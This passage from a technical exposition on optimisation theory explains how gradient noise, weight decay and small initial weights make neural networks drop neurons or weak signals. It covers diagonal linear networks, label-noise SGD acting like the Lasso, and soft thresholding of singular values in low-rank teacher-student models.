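where the sum runs over the examples on which the neuron is active. Every push on $w$ is parallel to $D$. The part of $w$ at right angles to $D$ therefore keeps its starting value, while the part along $D$ grows exponentially. If a neuron starts at size 0.001 and grows to size 1 in this way, it ends up within about 0.06 degrees of $D$. If it starts at size 1 and grows to 2, it can still be 30 degrees away.

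All neurons that are active on the same examples and have positive outgoing weights therefore turn towards the same direction. A neuron may gain or lose active examples as it turns, which changes $D$, but the data allow only a limited number of final directions. Maennel and colleagues showed that, in the limit of tiny weights and a tiny learning rate, the training data determine a finite set of functions, and a network of any width learns one of them.

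The 0.06 degrees is close to the 0.045 degrees in the nine-point run, where the initial weights were also about 0.001. If the neurons in that run grew to a size of about 1, early alignment alone could account for clusters that tight.

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, made the argument rigorous for gradient flow. They proved that neurons align while still small if the initial weights are below a scale that depends on the data but not on the network's width. In most earlier studies that worked out the whole course of training, neurons aligned with one or two directions.

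They also found that alignment can leave a network too simple to fit its data. For example, two ReLU neurons can exactly fit three points at about −1, 0 and 1 with labels of about 1, 0.1 and 1. But if the initial weights are small and each neuron's outgoing weight is at least as large as its incoming ones, all the useful neurons align in one direction and are active on all three points. The network then behaves like a single neuron and ends at the best-fitting straight line, which is nearly flat at 0.7. This happens at any width, because no neuron is left in a direction that would reduce the loss.

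Their follow-up, *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024), proves a similar result for a restricted data model. Once the number of examples exceeds roughly $d^3 \log d$ for $d$-dimensional inputs, the network learns approximately the least-squares linear fit, whatever its width.

### How to tell the causes apart

Varying the learning rate or the batch size can't separate the effect of gradient noise from that of weight decay. The noise strength $c^2$ is proportional to η/b, and the rank bound of Galanti and colleagues is proportional to b/(ηλ), so smaller batches and higher learning rates favour a smaller network through both mechanisms. Label noise is a better control because it raises $c^2$ without changing η, $b$ or λ.

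The table gives the expected result of each change if only one cause is at work.

| Change to training | Gradient noise | Weight decay | Small initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set λ to zero | Collapse remains | Collapse disappears | Collapse remains |
| Use the full-batch gradient | Collapse disappears | Collapse remains, perhaps at a higher rank | Collapse remains |
| Start from larger weights | Collapse may remain | Collapse remains, after longer training | Collapse disappears |
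| Add label noise | More collapse, up to a point | Little change | Little change |

Timing also helps tell these effects apart. Early alignment happens before the loss falls much, whereas weight decay takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 20,000 with the image-classifier settings above.

*Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made the first comparison in the table for neural collapse, a late stage of training in which a classifier's last hidden layer gives nearly the same output for all images of a class. Across about 3,900 runs with batches of 128, it found that networks needed weight decay to reach this stage within practical training times. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) reached the same conclusion for networks that predict numbers.

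Weight decay helps produce neural collapse, and part of the reason can be proved. Neural collapse requires the last layer's weights, summed over the classes, to be zero. With a softmax output, SGD alone keeps these sums at their starting values regardless of batch noise, while weight decay shrinks them at every step. Neural collapse is a more specific state than having dead or duplicated neurons, so this result does not show what causes them.

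Removing weight decay can also reduce the noise. Many image classifiers use normalisation layers, which make the output independent of the length of the weight vectors that feed them. The gradient for these weights is inversely proportional to their length, so at the same learning rate each step turns short weight vectors further than long ones. Weight decay keeps them short, which keeps the noise strong. Galanti and colleagues found that batch size hardly mattered without decay, but their networks had normalisation layers, so removing decay may also have weakened the noise. A fair comparison would raise the learning rate as the weights grow, to keep the noise at the same relative strength.

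The cleanest test would start from a network that has already collapsed. A neuron whose weights are exactly zero stays that way under any of these training methods, so the experimenter would first have to move its weights slightly away from zero. Four copies of the network could then continue training with both noise and weight decay, noise only, decay only, or neither. If the neuron grows back only in the copies without noise, noise was holding it at zero. If it grows back whenever either one is missing, both were needed to hold it there.

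## Sparse regression: where the effect of noise can be solved exactly

In deep networks, small initial weights, weight decay and gradient noise act together, and only careful experiments can separate their effects. In a much smaller model, the diagonal linear network, theorists can calculate where training ends and how gradient noise changes that endpoint. This network has no activation function, and no two inputs share a hidden neuron. It is a linear regression with prediction $\beta \cdot x$, but each coefficient is a difference of two squares, $\beta_j = u_j^2 - v_j^2$, and training adjusts $u_j$ and $v_j$.

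When there are more coefficients than training examples, infinitely many choices of β fit the data exactly. Ordinary linear regression, trained from zero by gradient descent or SGD, ends at the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. This fit is poor when the true β is sparse, meaning only a few inputs matter, because it spreads the prediction over all the inputs. The diagonal network can represent the same predictions as ordinary regression, so if it finds a sparser solution, the cause must be its training.

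### How the initial scale selects a solution

Let $r_i = \beta \cdot x_i - y_i$ be the error on example $i$, and let the loss be $L = \frac{1}{4n}\sum_i r_i^2$. Write $g_j = \frac1n\sum_i r_i x_{ij}$. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{du_j}{dt} = -g_j\,u_j, \qquad \frac{dv_j}{dt} = g_j\,v_j.$$

The product $u_jv_j$ therefore never changes. If all the weights start at α, β starts at zero and $u_jv_j$ stays at $\alpha^2$. The logarithm of $u_j/v_j$ changes at the rate $-2g_j$, so at the end of training it is a weighted sum $\sum_i s_i x_{ij}$, where each training example has one weight $s_i$ that is the same for every coefficient. Combining the two facts gives

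$$\beta_j = 2\alpha^2 \sinh\Big(\sum_i s_i x_{ij}\Big).$$

Only one β of this form fits the data exactly, so the data and α determine where gradient flow ends.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues showed in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020) that, among all exact fits, this β minimises a penalty whose form depends on α. The penalty is close to the squared L2 norm (the sum of squares) when α is large, and close to the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), which favours sparse solutions, when α is small.

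Take a single training example with inputs 1 and 0.9 and label 1. The exact fit with the smallest L2 norm is about (0.55, 0.50), and the one with the smallest L1 norm is (1, 0). The formula above gives these solutions:

| Initial scale α | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 0.0001 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.99 | 0.01 |

As α shrinks, the solution approaches the sparse one very slowly. Woodworth and colleagues proved that an exponentially small α is enough to get close to the smallest L1 norm, whereas a moderately large α already gives almost exactly the smallest L2 norm. They suggested that this is why experiments on low-rank matrices had trouble showing the small-α behaviour. Tiny initial weights also slow training, because the loss has a saddle point where all the weights are zero.

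If $k$ of $d$ coefficients are nonzero, the L1 solution generalises well from roughly $k \log d$ examples, while the L2 solution needs a number of examples proportional to $d$.

### Gradient noise lowers the effective scale

An SGD step uses the value of $g_j$ on a batch and has a finite length:

$$u_j \leftarrow (1-\eta g_j)\,u_j, \qquad v_j \leftarrow (1+\eta g_j)\,v_j.$$

Each step multiplies the product $u_jv_j$ by $1 - \eta^2 g_j^2$. Gradient flow keeps this product constant, but here it shrinks whenever $g_j$ is not zero, unless the step is so large that it overshoots. The final solution is close to the one that gradient flow would have reached from a smaller initial scale.

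Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved this and gave a formula for the effective scale:

$$\alpha_{\infty,j} = \alpha\,\exp\left(-2\eta\,h_j\int_0^\infty L\,dt\right), \qquad h_j = \frac1n\sum_i x_{ij}^2.$$

Here $t$ is training time, so the integral is η times the loss summed over all steps. The constant comes from the update above. With batches of one example, $g_j^2$ averages about $h_j$ times the mean squared error, or $4h_jL$. Each step therefore multiplies $u_jv_j = \alpha^2$ by about $1 - 4\eta^2h_jL$, and α by about $1 - 2\eta^2h_jL$.

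The proof covers a stochastic differential equation whose noise imitates that of SGD, and the result holds with high probability if η is small enough. In the formula, the effective scale keeps falling for as long as the loss stays high, so slow training is an advantage. Pesme and colleagues also showed that the loss integral grows as α shrinks. As a result, under a somewhat stronger assumption, the ratio $\alpha_\infty/\alpha$ is at most a constant times a positive power of α. A reduction of this size is useful because, in the table, cutting the scale a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, only halves the unwanted coefficient.

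Their experiment used 40 examples with 100 normally distributed inputs, of which 5 had nonzero coefficients. The labels had no errors. SGD and full-batch gradient descent used the same learning rate, the highest at which training converged. SGD ended closer to the true coefficients at every initial scale they tried between 0.0001 and 0.1, and its squared error was less than a tenth of gradient descent's. When they repeated SGD from α = 0.1 with different random draws, the run with the larger loss integral found the better solution.

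To test the formula, they ran SGD from α = 0.01, calculated $\alpha_\infty$ from the losses along the way, and started full-batch gradient descent from $\alpha_\infty$. Gradient descent reached approximately the same solution as SGD. So in this model, a smaller starting scale can reproduce almost all of the effect of gradient noise on the final solution.

The noise fades as the loss approaches zero, so $\alpha_\infty$ stays positive. The unwanted coefficients end up small, but not exactly zero.

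### Large learning rates with and without noise

The factor $1-\eta^2g_j^2$ also applies to full-batch gradient descent, because it too takes finite steps. In *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) proved that the product of these factors gives the effective scale for both methods, up to a small correction, for any sequence of learning rates with which training converges. A larger learning rate lowers the effective scale for both. But in an experiment with 20 examples, 30 inputs, 3 nonzero coefficients and α = 0.1, raising the learning rate improved the SGD solution and made the full-batch solution worse.

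The reason is that the two methods lower the scale of different coefficients. Suppose that the three nonzero true coefficients all equal 1 and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. At the first step β is zero, so the errors are the labels with their signs reversed. For a single example, $g_j^2$ is then 5 on average if input $j$ has a nonzero true coefficient and 3 if it does not. If the gradient is averaged over all 20 examples before squaring, these values fall to about 1.2 and 0.15. Full-batch descent therefore mainly lowers the scale of the coefficients that should be large. Coefficients with a lower scale are penalised more heavily, so the penalty falls most on the coefficients that should be large. SGD lowers all the scales by similar amounts, which keeps the penalty close to a plain L1 norm.

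Even and colleagues found that the first few steps largely determined this pattern. Just below the learning rate at which training diverges, the differences became extreme. Full-batch descent oscillated only in the coefficients that mattered and slowly pushed them toward zero, while under SGD all the coefficients fluctuated. For normally distributed inputs, the reduction is proportional to η/b, as with other effects of gradient noise.

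Pesme and colleagues' equation is accurate only for small learning rates. In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) kept the learning rate fixed and let the number of inputs $d$ grow. In their scaling, each step changes a weight by only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its size, so single weights do not overshoot as they did in the one-weight example with large steps. They proved that SGD's error on new data and average curvature follow fixed curves, with deviations that shrink as a power of $d$. Their stochastic equation also tracked SGD more closely at large learning rates than Pesme and colleagues' did.

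The proof requires uncorrelated, normally distributed inputs, though simulations suggest a similar result for correlated inputs. It also assumes a new example at every step, so there is no fixed training set to fit. The result can predict learning curves, but it doesn't show which of many exact fits SGD selects.

### Label noise and flat solutions

Gradient noise is closely related to label noise, but unlike label noise, it fades as a model fits its data. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* proves that, for squared loss, SGD with one example per step is the same as full-batch gradient descent with a particular label noise whose variance is proportional to the training loss.

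In the diagonal network, label noise of variance ζ² shrinks $u_jv_j$ by a fraction of at least about $\eta^2\zeta^2h_j$ per step on average, however well the network fits. The product goes to zero, so at most one of $u_j$ and $v_j$ stays nonzero. The effect on β follows from an argument that applies to any network trained on half the mean squared error.

Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, at a solution with zero loss. Label noise pushes the weights at random, and along a direction of curvature $k$ the variance of the push is $\eta^2\zeta^2k$ per step. The loss pulls the weights back by a fraction $\eta k$ of their distance. These balance when the variance of the distance is about $\eta\zeta^2/2$, whatever the curvature. A deviation with this variance raises the loss by $\tfrac12k \cdot \eta\zeta^2/2$ on average, so summing over all directions gives

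$$\text{average extra loss} \approx \frac{\eta\zeta^2}{4}\operatorname{Tr}H,$$

where the trace $\operatorname{Tr}H$ is the sum of the curvatures. The weights drift along the set of zero-loss solutions in the direction that lowers this extra loss, toward flatter solutions. Reaching zero loss takes on the order of $1/\eta$ steps, and the drift takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$.

Blanc and colleagues first proved this in 2020, but only for about $\eta^{-1.6}$ steps, in which the weights hardly move. Damian, Ma and Lee joined many such stretches in 2021. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, described the whole path over $1/\eta^2$ steps, in the limit of small $\eta$, for noise with any covariance. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves, for a class of networks with one hidden layer, that label-noise SGD gets close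 to the lowest trace among zero-loss solutions.

In the diagonal network the trace is

$$\operatorname{Tr}H = 4\sum_j h_j\,(u_j^2+v_j^2).$$

For a given $\beta_j = u_j^2 - v_j^2$, the sum $u_j^2 + v_j^2$ is smallest when one of the two weights is zero, where it equals $|\beta_j|$. The flattest exact fit therefore minimises $\sum_j h_j|\beta_j|$, a weighted L1 norm. Li and colleagues proved that label-noise SGD can recover $k$ nonzero coefficients from about $k \ln d$ examples, starting from almost any initial weights, including large ones. Full-batch gradient descent from very large initial weights can't do this. With 40 examples and 100 inputs, its expected error is at least 60% of the error from always predicting zero.

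The weights $h_j$ can change which solution has the smallest norm. In the example with inputs 1 and 0.9, the weighted norm is 1 for the solution (1, 0) and 0.9 for (0, 1.11). Label noise therefore selects the second input, while small initial weights select the first. The difference disappears if all the inputs have the same mean square.

Flat solutions are also not always simple. Arditi and colleagues trained linear residual networks with two inputs, two outputs and two layers to reproduce their input, and added label noise of different strengths to the two outputs. If the noise variance is 0.0001 in one output and nearly 2 in the other, the theory predicts that the first layer scales one direction by 0.1 and the second layer scales it back up by 10. Experiments came close to such predictions. If one output has no noise, there is no flattest solution, and the second layer's weights can grow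 without limit while the network computes the same function.

### From the Lasso to collapse

At finite noise strength, label noise also moves the network away from exact fits. Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, worked this out for nonnegative coefficients, $\beta_j = u_j^2$. By Itô's formula, the logarithm of $\beta_j$ changes on average at the rate

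$$-\left(2g_j + c^2h_j\right), \qquad c^2 = \frac{\eta\zeta^2}{b}.$$

The expression in brackets is the derivative of

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2 + c^2\sum_j h_j\beta_j$$

with respect to $\beta_j$. Minimising a squared error plus an L1 penalty is a standard statistical method called the Lasso, and the noise strength $c^2$ here sets the size of the penalty.

The double well that Chen and colleagues used to illustrate collapse is a special case of this model, with one coefficient, an input of 1 and a label of μ. The Lasso solution is then $\beta = \mu - c^2/2$, or zero if $c^2 > 2\mu$. The nonzero solution equals the average of $\theta^2$ in the double well, and $c^2 = 2\mu$ is its collapse threshold.

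With many coefficients and normally distributed inputs, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues found two regimes. When $c^2$ is below about twice the smallest true coefficient, all the irrelevant coefficients go to zero and the others fluctuate around values close to the truth. When $c^2$ is above about twice the largest one, every coefficient goes to zero, including the relevant ones. They did not determine what happens in between, and they assumed that the irrelevant inputs are not too correlated with the relevant ones.

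Their experiment had 40 examples, 100 inputs and 4 nonzero coefficients. With η = 0.1 and label-noise variance 0.001, both SGD and full-batch descent recovered the true sparse coefficients to within about 0.0016. Without label noise, neither did. Label noise also slows training. The appendix to *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* describes a million-step run in which label noise kept the training loss much higher than under plain SGD, but the solution was much better and still improving.

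The drift toward flat solutions and stochastic collapse are different effects. The drift selects among solutions that already fit the data, and the theory describes it in the limit as η, and with it $c^2$, goes to zero. Collapse happens at a finite noise strength and can leave the training loss high. In this model the Lasso penalty accounts for both. A tiny penalty only selects among exact fits, a moderate one slightly shrinks the useful coefficients, and a large one removes them, which returns the training loss to that of predicting zero.

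Some training methods use this preference for sparse solutions deliberately, by replacing each weight with the product of two parameters. Jacobs, Gadhikar and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization*, pointed out that these weights can get stuck at zero when they need to change sign. Their optimiser keeps a single weight and alternates an ordinary step with one that multiplies the weight by an exponential factor. It improved results on standard image benchmarks, especially for networks with most of their weights removed.

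### Learning which inputs matter

A network with several layers can ignore an irrelevant input in any of them. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, asked when the first layer does this. When it does, we can tell from its weights which inputs the network uses.

They first studied deep linear networks in which some inputs are uncorrelated with both the labels and the relevant inputs. Each step of full-batch gradient descent multiplies each first-layer weight from such an input by $1 - \eta a h_j$, where $a$ measures how strongly the later layers pass the signal on. SGD shrinks the weight by a further amount proportional to $\eta^2a^2/b$. As in the one-direction model, differences between batches shrink the weight even though they cancel on average.

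Under full-batch descent, the later layers often learn to ignore the signal first, which makes $a$ zero and stops the first-layer weights from changing. In a diagonal network with random initial weights, the probability that full-batch descent removes all the irrelevant inputs in the first layer is less than one over the depth raised to the number of irrelevant inputs. For two layers and ten irrelevant inputs, that is less than one in a thousand.

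SGD can continue to shrink these weights after the loss has stopped falling if the labels are noisy or the network cannot fit them exactly. In a two-layer diagonal network, an irrelevant input feeds a neuron that has one input, one output and no signal to learn, so μ is zero and any amount of noise is enough to make the neuron collapse. Beneventano and colleagues proved that this takes on the order of $b/(\eta^2R^2)$ steps, where $b$ is the batch size and $R^2$ is the average of $y^2x_j^2$. For η = 0.01 and $R^2 = 1$, that is about 10,000 steps with a batch size of 1 and a million with a batch size of 100. Their bound for deeper networks grows extremely fast with depth.

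They also trained nonlinear networks to predict the sine of the sum of only some of the inputs. All the networks reached similar losses, but only those trained with small batches had first-layer weights near zero for the other inputs. On handwritten digits, networks trained with smaller batches had first-layer weights that picked out the relevant pixels more clearly, with similar test losses. Gradient noise thus changed where the networks discarded irrelevant inputs but had little effect on how well they predicted.

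The result is less reliable for ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron learns only from the examples on which it is active, so its weight on an input that is irrelevant over the whole dataset can grow if that input correlates with the errors on those examples. In the experiments, the irrelevant weights shrank as in the linear case in some neurons but not in others.

Gradient noise also has no effect on inputs that are always zero, such as the corner pixels in the digit images. The first-layer weights from these pixels get no gradient from any batch, so without weight decay they keep their random initial values. With weight decay, full-batch gradient descent also shrinks the first-layer weights from irrelevant inputs toward zero exponentially fast.

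## Low-rank signals: how dropping weak ones can lower test error

Gradient noise affects which single inputs the diagonal network uses, but in a fully connected network a useful pattern is usually a combination of many inputs that changes many outputs at once. Chen and colleagues solved a teacher-student model of this kind to connect stochastic collapse with the error on new data. One network (the teacher) generates the training data and another (the student) learns from them. Because the teacher is known, the student's error on new data can be calculated directly from its weights.

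### One equation for each signal

The teacher is a low-rank matrix $\bar W$. If its rank is 8, it responds to eight combinations of the inputs, and the strength of each response is a singular value of $\bar W$. The labels are the teacher's outputs plus random errors. These errors are fixed in the dataset, unlike label noise, which is redrawn at every training step.

The student is a two-layer linear network, $f(x) = W_2W_1x$. With squared loss and suitably scaled inputs, it learns only from the sum of $yx^\top$ over the training examples, which equals $\bar W$ plus a random matrix caused by the label errors. The random matrix gives the sum full rank, so with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, the data contain 64 signals of nonzero strength, although only eight come from the teacher. Full-batch gradient descent eventually learns all 64 and so fits the label errors too.

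Chen and colleagues made four assumptions to split the student's training into one equation per strength:

- The inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This stops the signals from interfering through correlated inputs. It also requires at least as many examples as inputs.
- The label noise acts only along the singular directions of the data, with one independent random number for each strength. The noise therefore never mixes one signal with another.
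- The student's starting weights already line up with those directions. Together with the first two assumptions, this keeps the signals separate for the whole of training. No ordinary random initialisation has this property.
- The two layers start with equal weights for each signal, so one weight $w$ describes both layers.

The fourth assumption is mild because, if the two weights for a signal are $a$ and $b$, label noise makes $a^2 - b^2$ decay like $e^{-c^2t}$, where $c^2 = \eta\zeta^2$ as before. Gradient flow would keep this difference fixed.

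For a signal with strength $s$ in the data, the weight then follows

$$dw = (sw - w^3)\,dt + c\,w\,dB,$$

which is the double well from the one-direction model with μ replaced by $s$. The strength that the student has learned is $\hat s = w^2$, and Itô's formula gives

$$d\hat s = 2\hat s\left(s + \frac{c^2}{2} - \hat s\right)dt + 2c\,\hat s\,dB.$$

The noise appears to help the signal here, because $c^2/2$ is added to $s$. But that term describes the average over many runs. A typical run follows the logarithm,

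$$d\log\hat s = \left(2s - c^2 - 2\hat s\right)dt + 2c\,dB.$$

When $\hat s$ is small, its logarithm drifts at $2s - c^2$, so the student never learns a signal weaker than $c^2/2$, the same threshold as for a single weight. Chen and colleagues also solved the equation exactly. With $E(t) = e^{(2s-c^2)t + 2cB_t}$, the learned strength is

$$\hat s(t) = \frac{E(t)}{1/\hat s(0) + 2\int_0^t E(\tau)\,d\tau}.$$

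The numerator is the growth or decay of a very small signal, and the integral in the denominator makes a growing signal level off.

### Noise as soft thresholding

Signals above the threshold do not settle at one value. Substituting $\hat s = w^2$ into the steady-state density of the double well gives

$$p(\hat s) \propto \hat s^{\,s/c^2 - 3/2}\,e^{-\hat s/c^2}.$$

This is a gamma distribution with shape $s/c^2 - \tfrac12$ and scale $c^2$. Its mean is the shape times the scale, and its variance is the shape times the scale squared:

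$$\text{mean} = s - \frac{c^2}{2}, \qquad \text{variance} = c^2\left(s - \frac{c^2}{2}\right).$$

The mean equals the average of $\theta^2$ in the double well. For $c^2 = 0.4$, the threshold is 0.2, and the results for three example strengths are as follows.

| Strength in the data | Average learned strength | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.57 |

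Soft thresholding subtracts a fixed amount from every strength and sets to zero any that would become negative. The Lasso does this to a single coefficient, and here the same operation applies to singular values. *Training Diagonal Linear Networks with Stochastic Sharpness-Aware Minimization* reports a similar shrinkage when the random noise is added to the parameters themselves.

Weight decay has the same average effect as noise. In the same model without noise, decay of strength λ on both layers makes each learned strength settle at $s - \lambda$, so $\lambda = c^2/2$ reproduces the averages in the table. With decay, the learned strength for $s = 0.3$ stays at 0.1, but with noise it spends about half its time below 0.02 and occasionally rises far above its average.

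### Why the gain waits for a lower learning rate

Dropping a signal lowers the error on new data only if the signal is mostly noise. Suppose a direction has measured strength $s$ in the training data and true strength $\tau$ in the teacher. Learning the full $s$ contributes $(s-\tau)^2$ to the squared error on new data, and learning nothing contributes $\tau^2$. Dropping the signal is therefore better when $\tau < s/2$, meaning that less than half of the measured strength is real.

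In the example, suppose the signals of strength 0.1 and 0.3 are spurious and the one of strength 1.0 is entirely real. Full-batch gradient descent learns all three at exactly their strengths in the data, for a total squared error of $0.1^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.10$. With $c^2 = 0.4$, the average error during training is 0.41, almost all of it because the training noise shrinks the real signal and makes it fluctuate. Doubling $c^2$ to 0.8 puts both spurious signals below the threshold, but the student's average error rises to 0.64 while the noise lasts.

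Lowering the learning rate changes this, because $c^2$ is proportional to η. If the noise after the cut is negligible, the real signal returns to 1.0 within a few units of training time. The two spurious signals, which collapsed under $c^2 = 0.8$, are still close to zero, so the error falls almost to zero. If the learning rate is cut only tenfold, the remaining noise on the real signal would leave an error of about 0.08, slightly below 0.10.

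For a while after the learning-rate cut, the student has the strong signals at full strength but lacks the weak ones. The shrinkage from weight decay does not depend on the learning rate, so weight decay cannot produce this combination unless the experimenter also lowers λ.

The collapsed signals do come back if they are above the new threshold, but slowly. Without noise, a small signal grows along the curve

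$$\hat s(t) = \frac{s}{1 + \left(s/\hat s(0) - 1\right)e^{-2st}},$$

which is close to $\hat s(0)\,e^{2st}$ until the signal nears its full strength. The further it has fallen, the longer it needs. With $c^2 = 0.4$, the logarithm of a signal of strength 0.1 falls by 0.2 per unit of training time. After a tenfold cut in the learning rate it rises by 0.16 per unit. It therefore needs 1.25 times as much training time to return as it spent collapsing, and since each step now covers a tenth of the time, it needs about 12.5 times as many steps. This is why a longer phase at a high learning rate can improve the final result even after both the training loss and the test loss have stopped changing. (In 32-bit arithmetic, a weight that falls below about $10^{-45}$ becomes exactly zero and never returns.)

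The gain is temporary in this model. Given enough steps at the low learning rate, the student learns every signal above the new threshold, including the spurious ones, and its error rises again. Full-batch gradient descent from small weights also has a period of lower error, though a much shorter one than with noise, because it learns strong signals first and training can stop before it learns the weak ones. From a starting strength of 0.001, a signal of strength 1.0 is half learned after about 3.5 units of time and one of strength 0.1 after about 23.

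Timing mattered in the same way in Wang and Jacot's matrix completion runs, where the cut had to come after the rank dropped.

### The simulation

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on a student with 64 inputs and 64 outputs. The teacher had rank 8, with strengths spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and generated 1,024 noisy examples. They trained the student with a 1,000-step warm-up, then 50,000 steps at a learning rate of 3.0 and 10,000 steps at 0.3. They averaged the results over 256 runs on the same dataset.

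Stronger label noise pushed the learned strengths further below the strengths in the data and led to a lower test loss after the learning rate dropped. The stronger signals recovered first during the last phase. That phase had only a fiftieth of the training time of the previous one, so signals that had been collapsing throughout had little chance to recover.

The simulation satisfied all four assumptions, including the artificial noise and starting weights, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show whether ordinary training behaves the same way. The student was also not overparameterised in the usual sense, because its 8,192 parameters could not exactly fit the 65,536 noisy label values in its training data. Its excess capacity lay in its rank, which could reach 64 when 8 was enough.

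In a second version of the experiment, Chen and colleagues removed the artificial label noise and used ordinary SGD with different batch sizes, lowering the learning rate at step 53,000. Smaller batches gave a lower test loss. This version is a better test because batch noise does not act only along the singular directions of the data, so the benefit does not depend entirely on the second assumption.

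This version probably worked because the student could not fit the label errors, so its gradient noise never faded and acted much like label noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studied linear students trained on labels without errors. It kept the assumptions of whitened inputs, aligned signals and balanced layers, but derived the noise from the random draw of examples. SGD still learned the signals in order of strength, though more slowly than full-batch gradient descent, and each signal ended at its true strength.

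Their formula for the noise also shows why weak signals survive there. In a two-layer student, the noise on a very small signal has strength

$$c^2 = \frac{\eta}{b}\left(2s^2 + \zeta^2\right).$$

Without label noise, the condition $s < c^2/2$ becomes $s > b/\eta$. Only a very strong signal could meet it, and training would already be unstable at that learning rate. So in this model, batch noise can selectively remove weak signals only if something other than the signal itself, such as label errors, sustains the noise.

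### When the noise is not aligned with the signals

The assumption that noise acts only along the signals matters a great deal near zero. Take a student with one hidden neuron, $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, and let independent noise of the same variance act on every pairing of an input with an output. The argument that led to the outward push on whole neurons then gives

$$d\log\hat s = \left(2\tau - 2\hat s + (d-2)\,c^2\right)dt + \text{noise},$$

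where τ is now the strength of the data in the direction the neuron currently points. With $d = 1$ this is the equation of Chen and colleagues. With $d = 64$, the term $-c^2$ becomes $+62c^2$. Even if there is nothing to learn, the noise then sustains a random signal with an average strength of $31c^2$, so for this student there is no threshold at all.

Students with many hidden neurons behave differently, as Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion (2024), in *SGD vs GD*, showed. They put independent label noise on every output and made no assumption about the starting weights. They collected all the weights in one matrix θ, with a row for each hidden neuron, and followed the determinant of $\theta^\top\theta$, which is the product of the squared singular values. Gradient flow keeps this determinant constant. Label noise shrinks it at a rate that depends on the inputs and the noise, but not on the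 labels or the starting weights:

$$\det(\theta^\top\theta) \propto e^{-2c^2 k\operatorname{Tr}(X^\top X)\,t},$$

where $k$ is the number of outputs and $X$ holds the inputs.

The cause is the same as in the diagonal network. An SGD step on one example stretches one direction of the weights by $1 + \kappa$ and shrinks another by $1 - \kappa$, which multiplies the product of the singular values by $1 - \kappa^2$.

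For whitened inputs, 64 inputs and 64 outputs, the formula implies that the logarithms of the 128 singular values of θ fall by $32c^2$ per unit of time on average. The corresponding rate in the model of Chen and colleagues is $c^2/2$. Unaligned noise therefore removes surplus directions much faster on average, but the rates differ widely between directions. Varre and colleagues note that a falling determinant proves only that at least one singular value goes to zero. Their result also requires a hidden layer at least as wide as the inputs and outputs together, which here means 128 neurons, whereas Chen and colleagues' student had 64.

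To see which singular values fall, Varre and colleagues derived an equation for each of them in a network with one output and whitened inputs. Noise along a direction produces the familiar pull toward zero. Noise also makes singular values repel each other, because a random change that mixes two directions tends to enlarge the larger value and reduce the smaller.

Their equation shows that the repulsion is essential. With $p$ inputs and $p$ squared singular values, the noise affects the logarithm of the smallest one in three ways. Leaving aside the push from the data, and using the same unit throughout, sideways movement raises it by $p$, the pull toward zero lowers it by 2, and repulsion lowers it by at least $p - 1$. The total is −1 or less. Without repulsion, the total for 64 inputs would be +62. For the largest singular value, repulsion adds to the growth.

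This differs from soft thresholding, which subtracts the same amount from every signal. Varre and colleagues point out that the structured noise of Chen and colleagues leaves out the repulsion. Repulsion is not unique to label noise. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) derives it for noise of equal strength on every entry of a weight matrix.

However, Varre and colleagues analyse a network with one output, which has only one signal to learn. Their equation therefore describes surplus rank in the first layer and does not show whether a student keeps weak or strong signals. They also do not fully solve the equation. For two hidden neurons and noise so strong that the data hardly matter, they proved that the larger singular value tends to grow and the smaller one to shrink, though neither reaches zero in finite time.

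In a small experiment, Varre and colleagues trained ReLU networks on data from a teacher network with three neurons. The trained networks' neurons lined up with the teacher's three directions when training used label noise, but not when it started from the same weights without the noise.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, also studied a wide linear network with one output and random starting weights. They found that random fluctuations in the second layer first shrink the much larger first-layer weights, and then the neurons turn toward the true solution. The shrinking weakens as the second-layer weights approach the first-layer weights in size, so this phase is closer to a rebalancing of the layers than to collapse.

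In the same work, randomly changing 5 to 20% of the labels in each batch raised the CIFAR-10 test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained without weight decay or momentum by about 1.5%. The networks trained with label noise also lost less accuracy when pruned. This fits the idea that label noise removes surplus signals, but the experimenters did not measure which signals the networks had dropped.

Arditi and colleagues studied a case with no signal to learn, because the residual connections in their networks already reproduce the input. When they wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, label noise drove all the weights to zero without weight decay. This is compatible with the random signal of strength $31c^2$ in the one-neuron student, because that strength shrinks in proportion to the learning rate.

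### When the weak signals are real

Thresholding keeps or drops signals based only on their strength in the data, so it helps to the extent that weak signals are spurious. If all three signals in the worked example were real, full-batch gradient descent would make no error. But a student that had lost the two weaker signals under $c^2 = 0.8$ would have an error of 0.10 after the learning rate dropped, and would take a long time to correct it.

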